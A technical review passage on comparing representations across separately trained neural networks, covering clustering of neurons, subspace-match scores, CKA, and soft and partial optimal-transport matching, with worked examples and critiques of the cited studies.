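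Csiszárik and colleagues instead calculated the best unpenalised map directly. They tested it by stitching, feeding the early layers of one network through the map into the late layers of another. With two Inception V1 networks trained from different seeds to recognise face attributes, the stitched network kept between 98.7% and nearly 100% of the second network's accuracy at all nine layers they list. These figures are less impressive than they look, because always guessing the more common answer would keep 87.6% of that accuracy. Direct maps also worked fairly well at almost every layer of a small ten-layer network, but they ruined the accuracy at several layers of a ResNet-20.

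Training the map on the classification loss gave near-perfect accuracy on the ResNet-20. This is weaker evidence that the layers share a code, because *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) reports that maps trained this way fail basic checks, such as whether each layer is rated most similar to the corresponding layer of the other network. Still, the direct maps show that deep layers of separately trained networks can be linearly predictable, so it is hard to treat the poor AlexNet maps as evidence of features unique to one network.

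### Two ways of finding the groups

A sparse map lists predictors for each neuron but doesn't sort neurons into groups. Li and colleagues grouped the conv1 neurons with hierarchical agglomerative clustering. They built a table of all 192 neurons from both networks, in which the entry for two neurons is their mapping weight if they come from different networks and zero if they come from the same one. The procedure joins the pair with the largest entry, treats it as a single unit, and repeats. The similarity between two clusters is the average of the entries between their members. After 191 joins, all the neurons are in one tree.

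Most of the smallest clusters in the conv1 tree contain one neuron from each network. Slightly higher up, the tree has small mixed groups, including two with four neurons from each network.

Because the entries keep their signs, the method can miss the kind of group it is meant to find. In the opening example, three weights are 0.71 and one is −0.71. If the procedure joins $a_1$ and $b_1$ first, $a_2$ joins next, with an average similarity of 0.35 to that cluster (0.71 to $b_1$ and 0 to $a_1$). The similarities between $b_2$ and the three members are 0.71, −0.71 and 0, which average to 0, the same as for an unrelated neuron. If the procedure starts with $a_1$ and $b_2$, or with $a_2$ and $b_1$, it forms two pairs whose average similarity to each other is also 0. Absolute values would avoid this, but the published description uses the largest signed value.

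The other method, spectral clustering, starts from correlations instead of mapping weights, and the paper applies it to all five convolutional layers. It uses the correlations between every two neurons in the combined layer, whether they belong to the same network or to different ones. These define a graph in which an edge connects two neurons if their correlation is above a threshold, 0.2 in the published conv2 example. If $C$ holds the weights of the edges and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with each neuron's total edge weight, the graph's Laplacian is

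$$L=D-C.$$

When the graph consists of $k$ unconnected groups, $L$ has exactly $k$ independent eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero, which can be chosen so that each is constant on one group and zero elsewhere. The pattern is nearly the same when the groups are only weakly connected to each other. The method therefore uses each neuron's entries in the $k$ eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues as its coordinates. Neurons of the same group then lie close together, and the standard k-means algorithm sorts them into $k$ clusters.

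In the opening example, $a_2$ and $b_2$ are negatively correlated, so the graph has no edge between them, but the chain $b_2$–$a_1$–$b_1$–$a_2$ still connects all four neurons. Spectral clustering can therefore find the group that hierarchical clustering splits.

Li and colleagues set $k$ to 40 for conv1 and 100 for the other layers, then split the largest clusters further. In conv2, neurons 89, 90, 134 and 226 of Net1 fell into one cluster with neurons 2, 39 and 83 of Net2, and all seven respond to green objects. Another conv2 cluster contains three neurons from each network that respond to red and magenta objects. In conv1, several clusters consist of detectors for edges at the same angle, such as 135 degrees.

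These examples come from the clusters with the highest similarity between the networks, and the authors judged what each neuron responds to from the image patches that activate it most. The number of clusters is weak evidence of how many groups exist, because k-means returns $k$ clusters whether or not the layer has that many groups, and the authors did not compare the results with untrained networks. Some clusters contain neurons from only one network. The authors cut off their plots where the similarity between networks was zero, and the cutoffs suggest that this is true of at least 30 of the 130 final clusters in conv3, 55 of 155 in conv4 and 31 of 131 in conv5.

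### Partly local, slightly distributed

Li and colleagues used these results to address a long-standing debate about local and distributed codes. They argued that a one-to-one match suggests a local code, while a neuron that a few neurons in the other network predict well together, but not individually, suggests a slightly distributed code. A fully distributed code would need a dense map. They concluded that conv1 and conv2 mix local and slightly distributed codes.

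The evidence for the local part is good. Randomly rotating a layer's axes would leave few neurons with a near-exact match in another network. Many conv1 neurons have such a match, so that layer's axes are not arbitrary.

The case for a slightly distributed code is weaker, especially in conv2, where the sparse map looks as good as the dense one only because the dense map was undertrained. The best map in the table, at λ = 10⁻⁴, explains 33% of the variance, while the sparse map explains 22%. None of these maps explains most of the variance in conv2, so its neurons may need a denser code, a nonlinear map, or features that Net1 lacks.

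Csiszárik and colleagues repeated the L1 experiment on their ten-layer network and measured the accuracy of the stitched network. With directly fitted maps, accuracy dropped drastically once around 80–90% of the weights were zero. In the widest layers, which have 64 channels, a map with 90% zeros still uses about six neurons per prediction, while a one-to-one map would have 98% zeros. They concluded that the relationship between two layers typically involves more than pairing up neurons. This counts against treating few-to-one maps as a general property of trained networks. It doesn't refute the AlexNet result, where 4.7 of 96 neurons corresponds to 95% zeros, because narrow layers may need denser codes and accuracy can fall sharply after a modest loss in prediction.

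Counting weights also cannot show how distributed a code is. If Net1 has five near-copies of an edge detector, a map may use all five to predict the same detector in Net2, since averaging them would reduce their individual noise, even though each of the five is a local detector.

### Near-copies and changed axes

A group can therefore arise in two ways. Both networks may contain several near-copies of a single feature, or their neurons may span the same subspace along different axes, as in the opening example. These two cases can produce almost identical correlations between networks. Suppose each network has two neurons, and all four neurons output the same signal plus independent noise, with enough noise that any two of them correlate at 0.71. The table compares this case with the opening example.

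| | Near-copies | Changed axes |
|---|---|---|
| Correlations between the networks | 0.71 for all four pairs | 0.71 for three pairs, −0.71 for one |
| Correlation within each network | 0.71 | 0 |
| Variance explained by one partner | 50% | 50% |
| Variance explained by two partners | 59% | 100% |

If $m$ near-copies all correlate at $\rho$ with each other and with the neuron they predict, together they explain a share $m\rho^2/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ of its variance, so even an unlimited number of copies with a correlation of 0.71 would explain at most 71%. The two causes therefore differ in how much the neurons within a network correlate and in how much each extra partner improves the prediction.

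The hierarchical clustering cannot separate them because its table does not include how neurons of the same network relate. The sparse map is also ambiguous. When copies are exact, the L1 penalty is the same however training divides the weight among them, so the number of non-zero weights is partly accidental.

Spectral clustering uses the correlations within each network, and Li and colleagues plotted the average correlation within and between networks for every cluster, but they did not use these averages to tell the two causes apart. The method also favours near-copies, because their correlations are all positive and add edges to the graph, while neurons with changed axes may have no edges within their own network. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) similarly argues that grouping neurons by correlated activity is more likely to pick up redundant neurons than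 grouping them by the network's weights.

A change of axes preserves the number of dimensions, so two groups that span the same subspace without redundancy must have equal numbers of neurons. The green-object cluster has four neurons in Net1 and three in Net2, so either one of Net1's four is nearly a weighted sum of the other three, or the four represent something that Net2's three do not. The red-and-magenta cluster has three neurons in each network, which is compatible with both causes.

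Redundancy within a single network is well documented. Ayinde, Inanc and Zurada (2019), in *On Correlation of Features Extracted by Deep Neural Networks*, clustered each layer's features by similarity to count the redundant ones and found that network size and the activation function affected their number most. Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019), in *Frivolous Units*, call a neuron redundant if a linear combination of other neurons can reproduce its activity, and found more such neurons in wider networks. That definition includes near-copies, but also neurons whose activity combines that of two others without resembling either.

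Gurnee et al. were surprised by how many of the universal neurons in a GPT-2 language model seemed to duplicate one another, including 105 that respond to the start of a text. One possible reason is weight decay, a training penalty on squared weights. A single outgoing weight of 2 adds 4 to the penalty, whereas two copies with outgoing weights of 1 add 2 in total, although the second copy's incoming weights are penalized too. Gurnee et al. also suggest that the apparent duplicates may behave alike on common features but differ on rare ones, and so have separate roles.

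Whole groups of neurons can also be redundant with one another. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) kept random subsets of neurons from the last hidden layer of wide image classifiers and switched off the rest without retraining. Subsets above a critical size, about 100 of 512 neurons for a network trained on CIFAR-10, still classified the training images almost perfectly. A linear map from such a subset, which they call a clone, reconstructed the whole layer almost exactly, and the reconstruction errors looked like independent noise. Clones appeared only when the network was wide enough and was trained with weight decay until it classified all the training data correctly.

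Clones are redundant as groups, but their individual neurons need not be copies of one another. Two clones in one network could be near-copies as groups and still carry the same information along different axes. The result also concerns the last hidden layer, whereas the AlexNet groups with the clearest interpretations come from conv1 and conv2.

The best evidence that separately trained networks can share a subspace but use different axes within it comes from sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few features in a large dictionary. Each feature has a direction in activation space. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 layer, varying only their initial weights. About half the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared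 in at most 5%. Yet the subspace spanned by the features that rarely reappeared was close to the corresponding subspace in other runs.

Gerasimov and colleagues then built an artificial dataset with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Of these, 80 pointed in generic directions and 20 lay in a single plane, and each input was the sum of eight features. Autoencoders trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In additional tests, the learned subspaces still resembled one another across seeds. Features can therefore fail to match individually when autoencoders learn similar subspaces with different axes, although Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model.

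Neurons in separately trained networks have less freedom to change axes. Yamins and Nayebi's theorem implies that, when the next layers also correspond linearly, the ReLU neurons those layers use can change axes only approximately, or only among neurons that stay on for practically every input. Li and colleagues concluded that networks share small subspaces but not the axes within them. This is possible under those limits, but near-copies could have produced the groups they found. Testing whether two groups span exactly the same subspace is stricter and requires comparing the spans themselves.

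## A strict subspace test that found almost no correspondence

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) made that comparison of spans in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*. John Hopcroft, a coauthor, had also worked on the 2015 AlexNet experiments. The paper calls the earlier search for groups "somewhat heuristic" and replaces clustering with an exact definition of when two sets of neurons correspond. By that definition, most convolutional layers of the VGG and ResNet image classifiers that Wang and colleagues trained had almost nothing in common across seeds.

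### What counts as a match

A set $X$ of neurons in one network and a set $Y$ in the other correspond exactly when their activation vectors have the same span, which is the collection of all weighted sums of a set's vectors. The spans are equal when every vector in each set is a weighted sum of vectors in the other. The next layer can then compute the same weighted sums from $X$ as from $Y$, even if no neuron in $X$ resembles any neuron in $Y$.

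Trained networks practically never meet that condition exactly, so the definition includes a tolerance ε between 0 and 1. The sets form an ε-approximate match if

$$\mathrm{dist}(z_x,\mathrm{span}(z_Y))\le\varepsilon\,|z_x|\ \text{ for every } x\in X,\qquad \mathrm{dist}(z_y,\mathrm{span}(z_X))\le\varepsilon\,|z_y|\ \text{ for every } y\in Y.$$

Here $z_v$ is the activation vector of neuron $v$, $|z_v|$ is its length, and dist is the distance to the nearest point of the span. At ε = 0.1, the part of a neuron's vector that the other set cannot reproduce may be at most a tenth as long as the vector.

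Two matches always combine into a larger match, because adding neurons to one side can only bring its span closer to the neurons on the other. All the matches in a layer therefore combine into a single largest one, the maximum match $(X^*,Y^*)$. Wang and colleagues score a layer by the share of its neurons that belong to the maximum match, counting both networks:

$$s(\varepsilon)=\frac{|X^*|+|Y^*|}{|\mathcal X|+|\mathcal Y|},$$

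where $\mathcal X$ and $\mathcal Y$ are the full layers.

A simple match is a match that is not a union of smaller matches. Two near-duplicate neurons, one from each network, form a simple match, and the sum-and-difference pair from the previous section forms one with two neurons on each side. Every match is a union of simple matches (the decomposition theorem), though these may overlap and the same match may be built in several ways. Many one-to-one simple matches would mean that the networks correspond neuron by neuron, while having only large ones would mean that groups of neurons represent a shared space of signals without individual neurons corresponding.

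A simple match can contain a smaller match. In an example from the paper's supplement, neurons $x_1$ and $y_1$ both have the activation vector (1, 0), $x_2$ has (0, 1) and $y_2$ has (1, 1). For small ε, $x_1$ and $y_1$ match on their own, but $x_2$ and $y_2$ do not, because they are 45 degrees apart. All four neurons form a match, since $y_2=x_1+x_2$ and $x_2=y_2-y_1$. This match is simple because no smaller match includes $x_2$ or $y_2$.

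### Removing neurons until a match remains

The algorithm for the maximum match starts from the assumption that both layers match completely. It removes every neuron of the first network that lies too far from the span of the second network's neurons, then every neuron of the second that lies too far from the span of the first's survivors. It repeats both steps until nothing more drops out. (The published pseudocode compares the distance with ε instead of ε$|z|$, which agrees with the definition only for vectors of length 1.)

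Suppose $s_1$ to $s_4$ are unrelated signals of equal strength, and the two networks have these neurons:

$$x_1=s_1,\quad x_2=s_2,\quad x_3=s_3;\qquad y_1=s_1,\quad y_2=\frac{s_2+s_4}{\sqrt2},\quad y_3=\frac{s_2-s_4}{\sqrt2}.$$

With ε = 0.1, the first pass removes $x_3$ because the second network lacks $s_3$. It keeps $x_2$, which equals $(y_2+y_3)/\sqrt2$. The same pass removes $y_2$ and $y_3$. Both contain $s_4$, which the first network lacks, so each has a relative error of 0.71. The second pass removes $x_2$ because the neurons that reproduced it are gone. Only $x_1$ and $y_1$ remain, so the score is 2/6, or 0.33.

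The procedure cannot remove a neuron that belongs to a match. As long as all members of a match are still present, each is within tolerance of the others' span, and additional neurons cannot push it out of tolerance. The neurons left at the end form a match by definition, so they must be the maximum match.

A second algorithm finds a simple match that contains a given neuron. It starts from the maximum match and tries deleting each of the other neurons in turn, rerunning the first algorithm after each deletion and keeping the smaller result if it still contains the given neuron. When ε is above zero, one neuron may belong to many simple matches, and in the worst case their number grows exponentially with the width of the layer. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a randomised version of this search several times for each neuron and collected the distinct results to estimate how large simple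 matches tend to be.

### Results on VGG and ResNet

Wang and colleagues trained five networks from different seeds for each combination of architecture and dataset, and averaged the score over all ten pairs. On CIFAR-10 the validation accuracies ranged from 91.1% for VGG11 to 95.3% for ResNet34. They also compared VGG16 networks on ImageNet. The activation vectors hold outputs after ReLU on the validation images. For convolutional layers, they sampled as many entries as there were images, and repeated the sampling several times. The sample must have many more entries than the layer has neurons. Otherwise the vectors of almost any layer could span the whole space, and their neurons would all match.

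The maximum match was very small in most convolutional layers and close to zero in deep networks. It varied little between pairs of networks, so an unlucky seed does not explain the low values. Matches were higher near the input, and they were sometimes high near the output in the CIFAR-10 networks but not in the ImageNet networks.

For two layers, Wang and colleagues also give the size of the maximum match and plot the sizes of the simple matches:

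| Layer | ε | Neurons of one network in the maximum match | Sizes of simple matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the input | 0.300 | 44 | up to about 40, few of them small |
| Close to the output | 0.152 | 118 | about 85 to 110 |

Near the output, a typical simple match includes most of the neurons that match at all. The paper found a few small simple matches in the fully connected layers, and its supplement shows the images that most activate their neurons. But it concludes that almost no single neuron or small set of neurons learns a similar representation, even in layers close to the input or output.

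Wang and colleagues attribute the similarity near the input and output to the images and target outputs that the networks share. Two accurate networks have to produce nearly the same answers, so the layers just before the output must be similar too. Wang and colleagues explain that the ImageNet networks show no rise in similarity near the output because their accuracy is relatively low. At the input, both networks receive the same images, and each filter has few weights. A first-layer VGG filter covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, so before ReLU its output is a weighted sum of 27 numbers plus a constant. A layer of 64 such filters therefore has at most 28 independent signals, and nearly any set of 28 or more filters would span the same space, regardless of training.

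In an experiment in the supplement, two untrained networks also matched to some extent, which Wang and colleagues attribute to both drawing their weights from the same distribution. This supports the explanation for the input end, and it means that a score somewhat above zero is not evidence that training produced common features. The explanation for the output end is less secure, because two layers can lead to identical answers while sharing only the combinations of neurons that the output uses.

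### What ε means as a correlation

For two single neurons, the tolerance translates directly into a correlation. If $u$ and $v$ are centred activation vectors, their correlation ρ is the cosine of the angle between them. The multiple of $v$ nearest to $u$ leaves a remainder of length $|u|\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, so the pair matches when

$$\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\le\varepsilon.$$

| Tolerance ε | Lowest correlation that passes | Variance left unexplained, at most |
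|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 1% |
| 0.152 | 0.988 | 2.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.954 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 25% |
| 0.87 | 0.5 | 75% |

The last row shows Li and colleagues' threshold of 0.5. An AlexNet conv4 neuron that counted as matched in 2015 could therefore miss a tolerance of 0.1 by a factor of almost nine. At the tolerances in the first three rows, only neurons in that experiment with correlations close to 1 would pass as pairs.

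Larger sets have an advantage because many neurons together can reproduce a vector that no single one resembles, but the AlexNet maps suggest that this is not enough to meet such a tight tolerance. On the same scale, the dense conv1 map had a relative error of about 0.58 and the best conv2 map about 0.82. Even allowing for the undertrained maps, Wang and colleagues' low scores are roughly what the 2015 results predict at that tolerance, so the two experiments do not contradict each other.

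The conversion is only approximate, because Wang and colleagues did not centre the activation vectors. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the activation vectors of two unrelated neurons can point in similar directions just because both have positive averages. The vectors (1, 2, 1, 2) and (2, 2, 1, 1) have a correlation of 0, yet the cosine of the angle between them is 0.9, and they match at any tolerance above 0.44. Conversely, a neuron that equals another plus a constant correlates perfectly with it but may fail the test, even though the next layer's bias could cancel the constant.

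In the published NIPS 2018 reviews of *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, one referee noted that layers were highly similar only at ε = 0.5 and thought it "a bit heuristic" to conclude from this that the lower layers differ. On the scale above, a single pair of neurons still needs a correlation of 0.87 to match at ε = 0.5.

### Other ways in which the test is strict

The test requires matches to hold in both directions. In the worked example, the second network reproduces $x_2$ perfectly, but $x_2$ is unmatched because $y_2$ and $y_3$ also carry something else. A one-way prediction like the one Li and colleagues used would have counted $x_2$ as a success.

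The score also gives every neuron equal weight, however little its output changes, because the error is relative to the neuron's own length. Suppose each of two layers has two neurons. One carries a strong signal that both networks share, and the other carries a signal found only in its own network, with a hundredth of the variance. The score is 0.5, although the networks share 99% of the variance.

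Mixing those two signals within each network can lower the score further. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), lists the score as unaffected by any invertible linear mixing of a layer's neurons, on the grounds that mixing does not change the subspaces. Mixing does preserve the span of the whole layer, but it can change the spans of subsets, and the score depends on those when only part of a layer matches. If one network has neurons $s_1$ and $s_2$ and the other has $s_1$ and $s_3$, the score is 0.5. Replacing the first network's neurons with $(s_1+s_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(s_1-s_2)/\sqrt2$ lowers the score to zero at any tolerance below 0.71.

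Large simple matches can also contain neurons with close one-to-one partners. In a construction in the supplement, each of $n$ neurons has a near-duplicate in the other network, but the error of about 1.41ε is too large for the pair to match on its own. Every neuron also overlaps very slightly with all the others across the two networks, so the error shrinks as more pairs join the set, and it reaches ε when the set contains half of them. Every simple match therefore has $n/2$ neurons on each side. At ε = 0.152, however, the near-duplicates have a cosine of about 0.98, which would have put them among the best pairs in the 2015 table. Wang and colleagues use the construction only to prove that there can be exponentially many simple matches, but it also means that matches of 85 to 110 neurons do not rule out good one-to-one partners. The paper doesn't report the correlations that would show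 whether its own layers have them.

### Different networks or the wrong measure

The paper ends without settling whether the networks learned different representations or subspace match is a poor measure of similarity. Its authors also ask how anyone can interpret a network if every seed gives a different representation.

Johnson (2019), in *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations*, blamed the measure for the low correspondence. The paper presents two networks, each with two hidden neurons, that supposedly have identical outputs but no match in the hidden layer. The example does not work as printed, because on its two inputs the second network outputs 1 and −1, not 0, and one of its hidden neurons has exactly the same activation vector as both hidden neurons of the first.

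Two layers can share a signal even when none of their neurons match. For example, two ReLU networks could receive the inputs (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), with entries $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$. The first network's hidden neurons compute $x_1+x_2$ and $x_2$, and the second network's compute $x_1+x_3$ and $x_3$. Each network subtracts its second neuron from its first, so both output $x_1$ on all three inputs. The hidden activation vectors are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0) in the first network and (1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1) in the second, and nothing matches below a tolerance of 0.71. The layers share $x_1$ only as a combination of neurons. The NIPS referee who asked about ε also raised the possibility that a combination spread over all the neurons of both layers could be identical while no subset matched.

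Johnson also argues, less convincingly, that two unmatched sets may still span isomorphic spaces, meaning spaces with the same algebraic structure, and that we should then regard the representations as identical. But any two spaces with the same number of dimensions are isomorphic, so this standard would make any two layers with 64 independent neurons identical, even if they were trained on unrelated tasks.

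The more influential reply came from Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. They proposed a check that any measure of similarity ought to pass: given two networks that differ only in their seed, each layer should be most similar to the layer at the same position in the other network. They trained ten networks of ten layers on CIFAR-10 and tried several measures, though not subspace match. Linear regression identified the right layer 45.4% of the time. Their own measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), succeeded 99.3% of the time. For centred activation tables $A$ and $B$, with one row per input and one column per neuron, it is

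$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\|B^{\mathsf T}A\|_F^2}{\|A^{\mathsf T}A\|_F\,\|B^{\mathsf T}B\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared covariances between all neurons of one layer and all neurons of the other, so strong signals dominate. The two layers that share only their strong signal, which score 0.5 on subspace match, have a CKA of 0.9999.

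Kornblith and colleagues also found that the similarity was concentrated in the directions with the most variance, which were far fewer than the neurons. In the last layer before the output, which had 64 neurons, the shared subspace had about 10 dimensions, the number of classes in CIFAR-10. This largely explains the low scores. If 90% of every neuron's variance lies in a subspace that both networks share, and the rest is unrelated to anything in the other network, then each neuron has a relative error of at least $\sqrt{0.1}$, or 0.32, and at ε = 0.3 the algorithm removes them all.

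However, a high CKA does not show whether individual neurons match. CKA does not change when either layer is rotated, so the sum-and-difference pair scores 1, just as two identical neurons would. Later work has not settled on one correct measure either. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of six tests for similarity measures, found none that performed well on every test and in every domain.

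## Partial matching and the comparison with rotated axes

Correlating neurons pair by pair is still the direct way to find counterparts. But one-to-one matching has to give every neuron a partner, and the 2015 experiment had no baseline. Meenakshi Khosla, Alex Williams and their coauthors have since developed a matching method that can leave neurons unmatched, and a baseline that rotates one network's activations before matching.

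### Soft matching

One-to-one matching needs two layers of the same width. Khosla and Williams removed that restriction by letting a neuron divide its match among several partners. They used optimal transport, the mathematics of moving goods at the lowest total cost. Each of one network's $N_x$ neurons supplies $1/N_x$ of the goods, and each of the other network's $N_y$ neurons receives $1/N_y$ of them. The cost of moving goods between two neurons increases with the difference between their activation vectors.

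A shipping plan is a table $P$, the transport matrix, with a row for each neuron of the first network and a column for each neuron of the second. The entry $P_{ij}$ is the share of the whole stock that goes from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$. No entry may be negative, every warehouse must empty and every shop must fill:

$$\sum_j P_{ij}=\frac1{N_x}\ \text{ for every } i,\qquad \sum_i P_{ij}=\frac1{N_y}\ \text{ for every } j.$$

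The soft matching distance between the layers is the cost of the cheapest plan,

$$d(X,Y)=\sqrt{\min_P\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,\|x_i-y_j\|^2},$$

where $x_i$ and $y_j$ are activation vectors. If every vector is centred and has length 1, the cheapest plan is also the one that maximises $\sum_{ij}P_{ij}r_{ij}$, where $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between the two neurons. That maximum is the soft matching score. When the layers have equal widths, the best plan never needs to split a neuron, so the score equals the average correlation after one-to-one matching.

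The score behaves differently from semi-matching when the widths differ. In Khosla and Williams' earlier example, call the two unrelated three-neuron networks X and Y, and the six-neuron network Z. Z contains a copy of every neuron in X and Y, which is why semi-matching scored both at 1 against it. The best plan for X and Z, with the copies of X's neurons in the first three columns, is

$$P=\frac16\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&1&0&0\\0&1&0&0&1&0\\0&0&1&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

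Each neuron of X has a weight of one third, but its copy in Z can receive only one sixth. The other sixth must go to the neurons that Z shares with Y, where the similarity is zero. Half the total weight is therefore matched between identical neurons and half between unrelated ones, which gives a score of 0.5. Semi-matching also gives 0.5 when it starts from Z, but soft matching gives 0.5 whichever network it starts from.

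Extra copies of a neuron can lower the soft matching score even when neither network has a feature that the other lacks. If Z instead had four copies of X's first neuron and one copy of each of the others, the score would be 0.67, because X's first neuron has only a third of X's mass while its four copies have two thirds of Z's. Semi-matching would give 1 in both directions. Li and colleagues' hypothetical face filters raised the same issue.

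Khosla and Williams also wanted a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning the distance from X to Y never exceeds the distance from X to Z plus the distance from Z to Y. In the example with X, Y and Z, the distances are 1.41, 1 and 1.

### Leaving neurons unmatched

Soft matching still has to ship the whole stock, so a neuron with no counterpart goes to whichever neurons have room. Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026), in *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, relaxed this requirement. (Kapoor and Khosla also worked on the 2025 comparison of ResNet and VGG networks.) Their plan $T$ ships only a chosen share $s$ of the stock, between 0 and 1:

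$$\sum_j T_{ij}\le\frac1{N_x},\qquad \sum_i T_{ij}\le\frac1{N_y},\qquad \sum_{i,j}T_{ij}=s.$$

At $s=1$ this is soft matching. Below that, the plan with the highest total correlation leaves out the stock that is hardest to place.

In the three-neuron example of one-to-one matching, the full matching had an average correlation of 0.60. At $s=2/3$, partial matching drops the weak pair of 2 and c, and the average rises to 0.83. At $s=1/3$, it keeps only the pair of 1 and a, which has a correlation of 0.95. For any two networks, the average correlation of the matched neurons on the inputs used for matching cannot fall as $s$ shrinks, so a high score at a small $s$ is not evidence that two layers are alike.

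Partial matching does not satisfy the triangle inequality, as X, Y and Z show. At $s=0.5$, the plan for X and Z can move all the required mass between identical neurons, and so can the plan for Z and Y, so both costs are 0. X and Y have nothing in common, so their cost is 0.5, which exceeds the sum of the other two. Partial matching therefore favours wide layers, as semi-matching does. Kapoor and colleagues treat it as a comparative tool rather than a strict distance, and point to a newer form of partial transport that does satisfy the inequality.

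### Choosing the matched share

Since the score depends on $s$, someone has to choose it. Kapoor and colleagues compute the cost $\zeta(s)=\sum_{ij}T_{ij}(1-r_{ij})$ on a grid of values of $s$ and choose the value where the cost curve bends most sharply, known as its elbow. They measure the bend at the $i$-th grid point by

$$\zeta_{i+1}-2\zeta_i+\zeta_{i-1}$$

and take the point where its absolute value is largest.

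In the three-neuron example, the costs at $s=0$, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 are 0, 0.017, 0.117 and 0.400. The bend is 0.083 at 1/3 and 0.183 at 2/3, so the rule chooses 2/3. Matching the first, second and third neurons adds 0.05, 0.30 and 0.85 to the sum of $1-r$, and the rule chooses the point just before the largest jump between these amounts.

The elbow rule works when the neurons divide into good and bad matches, but not when correlations decline gradually. If five pairs have correlations of 0.9, 0.75, 0.6, 0.45 and 0.3, each match has a correlation 0.15 lower than the previous one, so the curve bends equally everywhere. Kapoor and colleagues warn that the rule typically fails on smooth curves, and that a common sign of failure is a chosen value near either end of the range. They call the elbow a "user-dependent choice" and recommend inspecting the curve, or using the area under it instead.

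They tested the rule on artificial data with 120 neurons in one population and 190 in the other. In each population, 100 neurons carried signal and the rest were pure noise. They made each signal neuron by mixing a few hidden factors. A neuron and its counterpart shared the same factors, but their mixing weights were drawn separately.

The rule chose $s=90/190$, or about 0.47. The 100 signal neurons make up 100/190 of the larger population, about 0.53, so the rule left out roughly a tenth of what could be matched. Kapoor and colleagues consider this a faithful separation of signal from noise, which is fair, since the choice was close and erred towards caution. But even the ideal value would give the shared fraction of the larger population only, because the shared neurons make up 53% of that population and 83% of the smaller one.

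A second simulation compared two models to see which better resembles a reference population of 100 neurons. Model A contains all 100 signal neurons plus 60 noise neurons, while model B has 100 neurons, 80 of which match the reference.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Soft matching (everything matched) | 0.339 | 0.415 |
| Partial matching, $s$ chosen by the elbow rule | 0.715 | 0.645 |

Kapoor and colleagues count A as the correct answer, and only partial matching chooses it. Full matching puts A at a disadvantage because A's signal neurons hold 62.5% of its total mass, while B's matching neurons hold 80%. The partial scores must be averages over the matched mass, because a plain total could hardly rise from 0.339 to 0.715 when the transport plan moves less mass. If the rule chose a different $s$ for each model, part of the gap between 0.715 and 0.645 could come from $s$.

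Whether A should win depends on why the extra neurons are there. In brain recordings, which Kapoor and colleagues also study, they could come from faulty channels, in which case ignoring them makes sense. In a trained network, they are part of the network and can affect its output. A measure of how much of one network corresponds to another can therefore reasonably favor the model with 80% of its neurons matched over the one with 62.5%.

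### Matched and unmatched neurons in ResNet-18

Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to two ResNet-18 image classifiers that they trained on ImageNet from different seeds. They used the output at the centre of each channel's map, so each channel's activation vector has one entry per image.

They first checked whether partial matching leaves out the right neurons by comparing it with a brute-force ranking. The brute-force procedure tries removing each neuron, recomputes the soft matching each time, permanently deletes the neuron whose removal improves the score most, and repeats with the rest. In the early, middle and late layers they examined, dropping the neurons that partial matching left out gave almost the same scores as dropping those that brute force ranked lowest. For a layer of 512 neurons, the brute-force procedure as printed needs about 131,000 matchings, whereas partial matching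 needs one for each value of $s$.

This is good evidence that the shortcut works, but weaker evidence that the remaining neurons have the same function in both networks, because both methods are designed to increase the same correlation score.

A third method, which ran soft matching once and kept the neurons with the highest correlations to their partners, performed poorly. Kapoor and colleagues say it failed because individual correlations don't capture the matching as a whole. The earlier example shows how this can matter. One-to-one matching separated neurons 1 and a, which were each other's best match, and the better of the two pairs it chose has a correlation of 0.85. Partial matching at $s=0.5$ finds the pair 1 and a, which has a correlation of 0.90.

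The loss in that example is small, however. A large loss is surprising for two layers of equal width, because keeping the best pairs of a one-to-one matching can't give a lower average than keeping all of them. One possible cause is the published pseudocode, which keeps the first $k$ entries of a sorted list of correlations. The paper doesn't specify the sort order, and many standard functions sort from lowest to highest, so the method may have kept the worst pairs.

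Kapoor and colleagues also generated the image that most excites each neuron. They repeatedly changed an image's pixels to raise the neuron's output, using random shifts and crops and a smoothness penalty to keep the result from turning into noise. The two networks' images looked nearly identical for neurons in the top 10% of the ranking but showed different patterns for those in the bottom 10%.

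These images provide evidence beyond the correlations, since the matching did not use them. But like the image patches from AlexNet, they show only the extremes. Nobody counted how many pairs look alike, and the middle 80% of the ranking in ResNet-18 could contain mostly close counterparts or mostly loose ones.

Kapoor and colleagues report no elbow-chosen $s$ for the ResNet-18 networks, so they give no single estimate of the share of neurons that correspond. They instead vary $s$ across its range. The only chosen shares they give for real data are for fMRI, which records brain activity in small blocks of tissue called voxels. They matched voxels between two people for 15 pairs of visual brain areas, and the share of voxels kept ranged from 0.42 to 0.99. The share was 0.99 in seven of the 15 cases, so close to the end of the range that, by their own guidance, the elbow rule may have failed.

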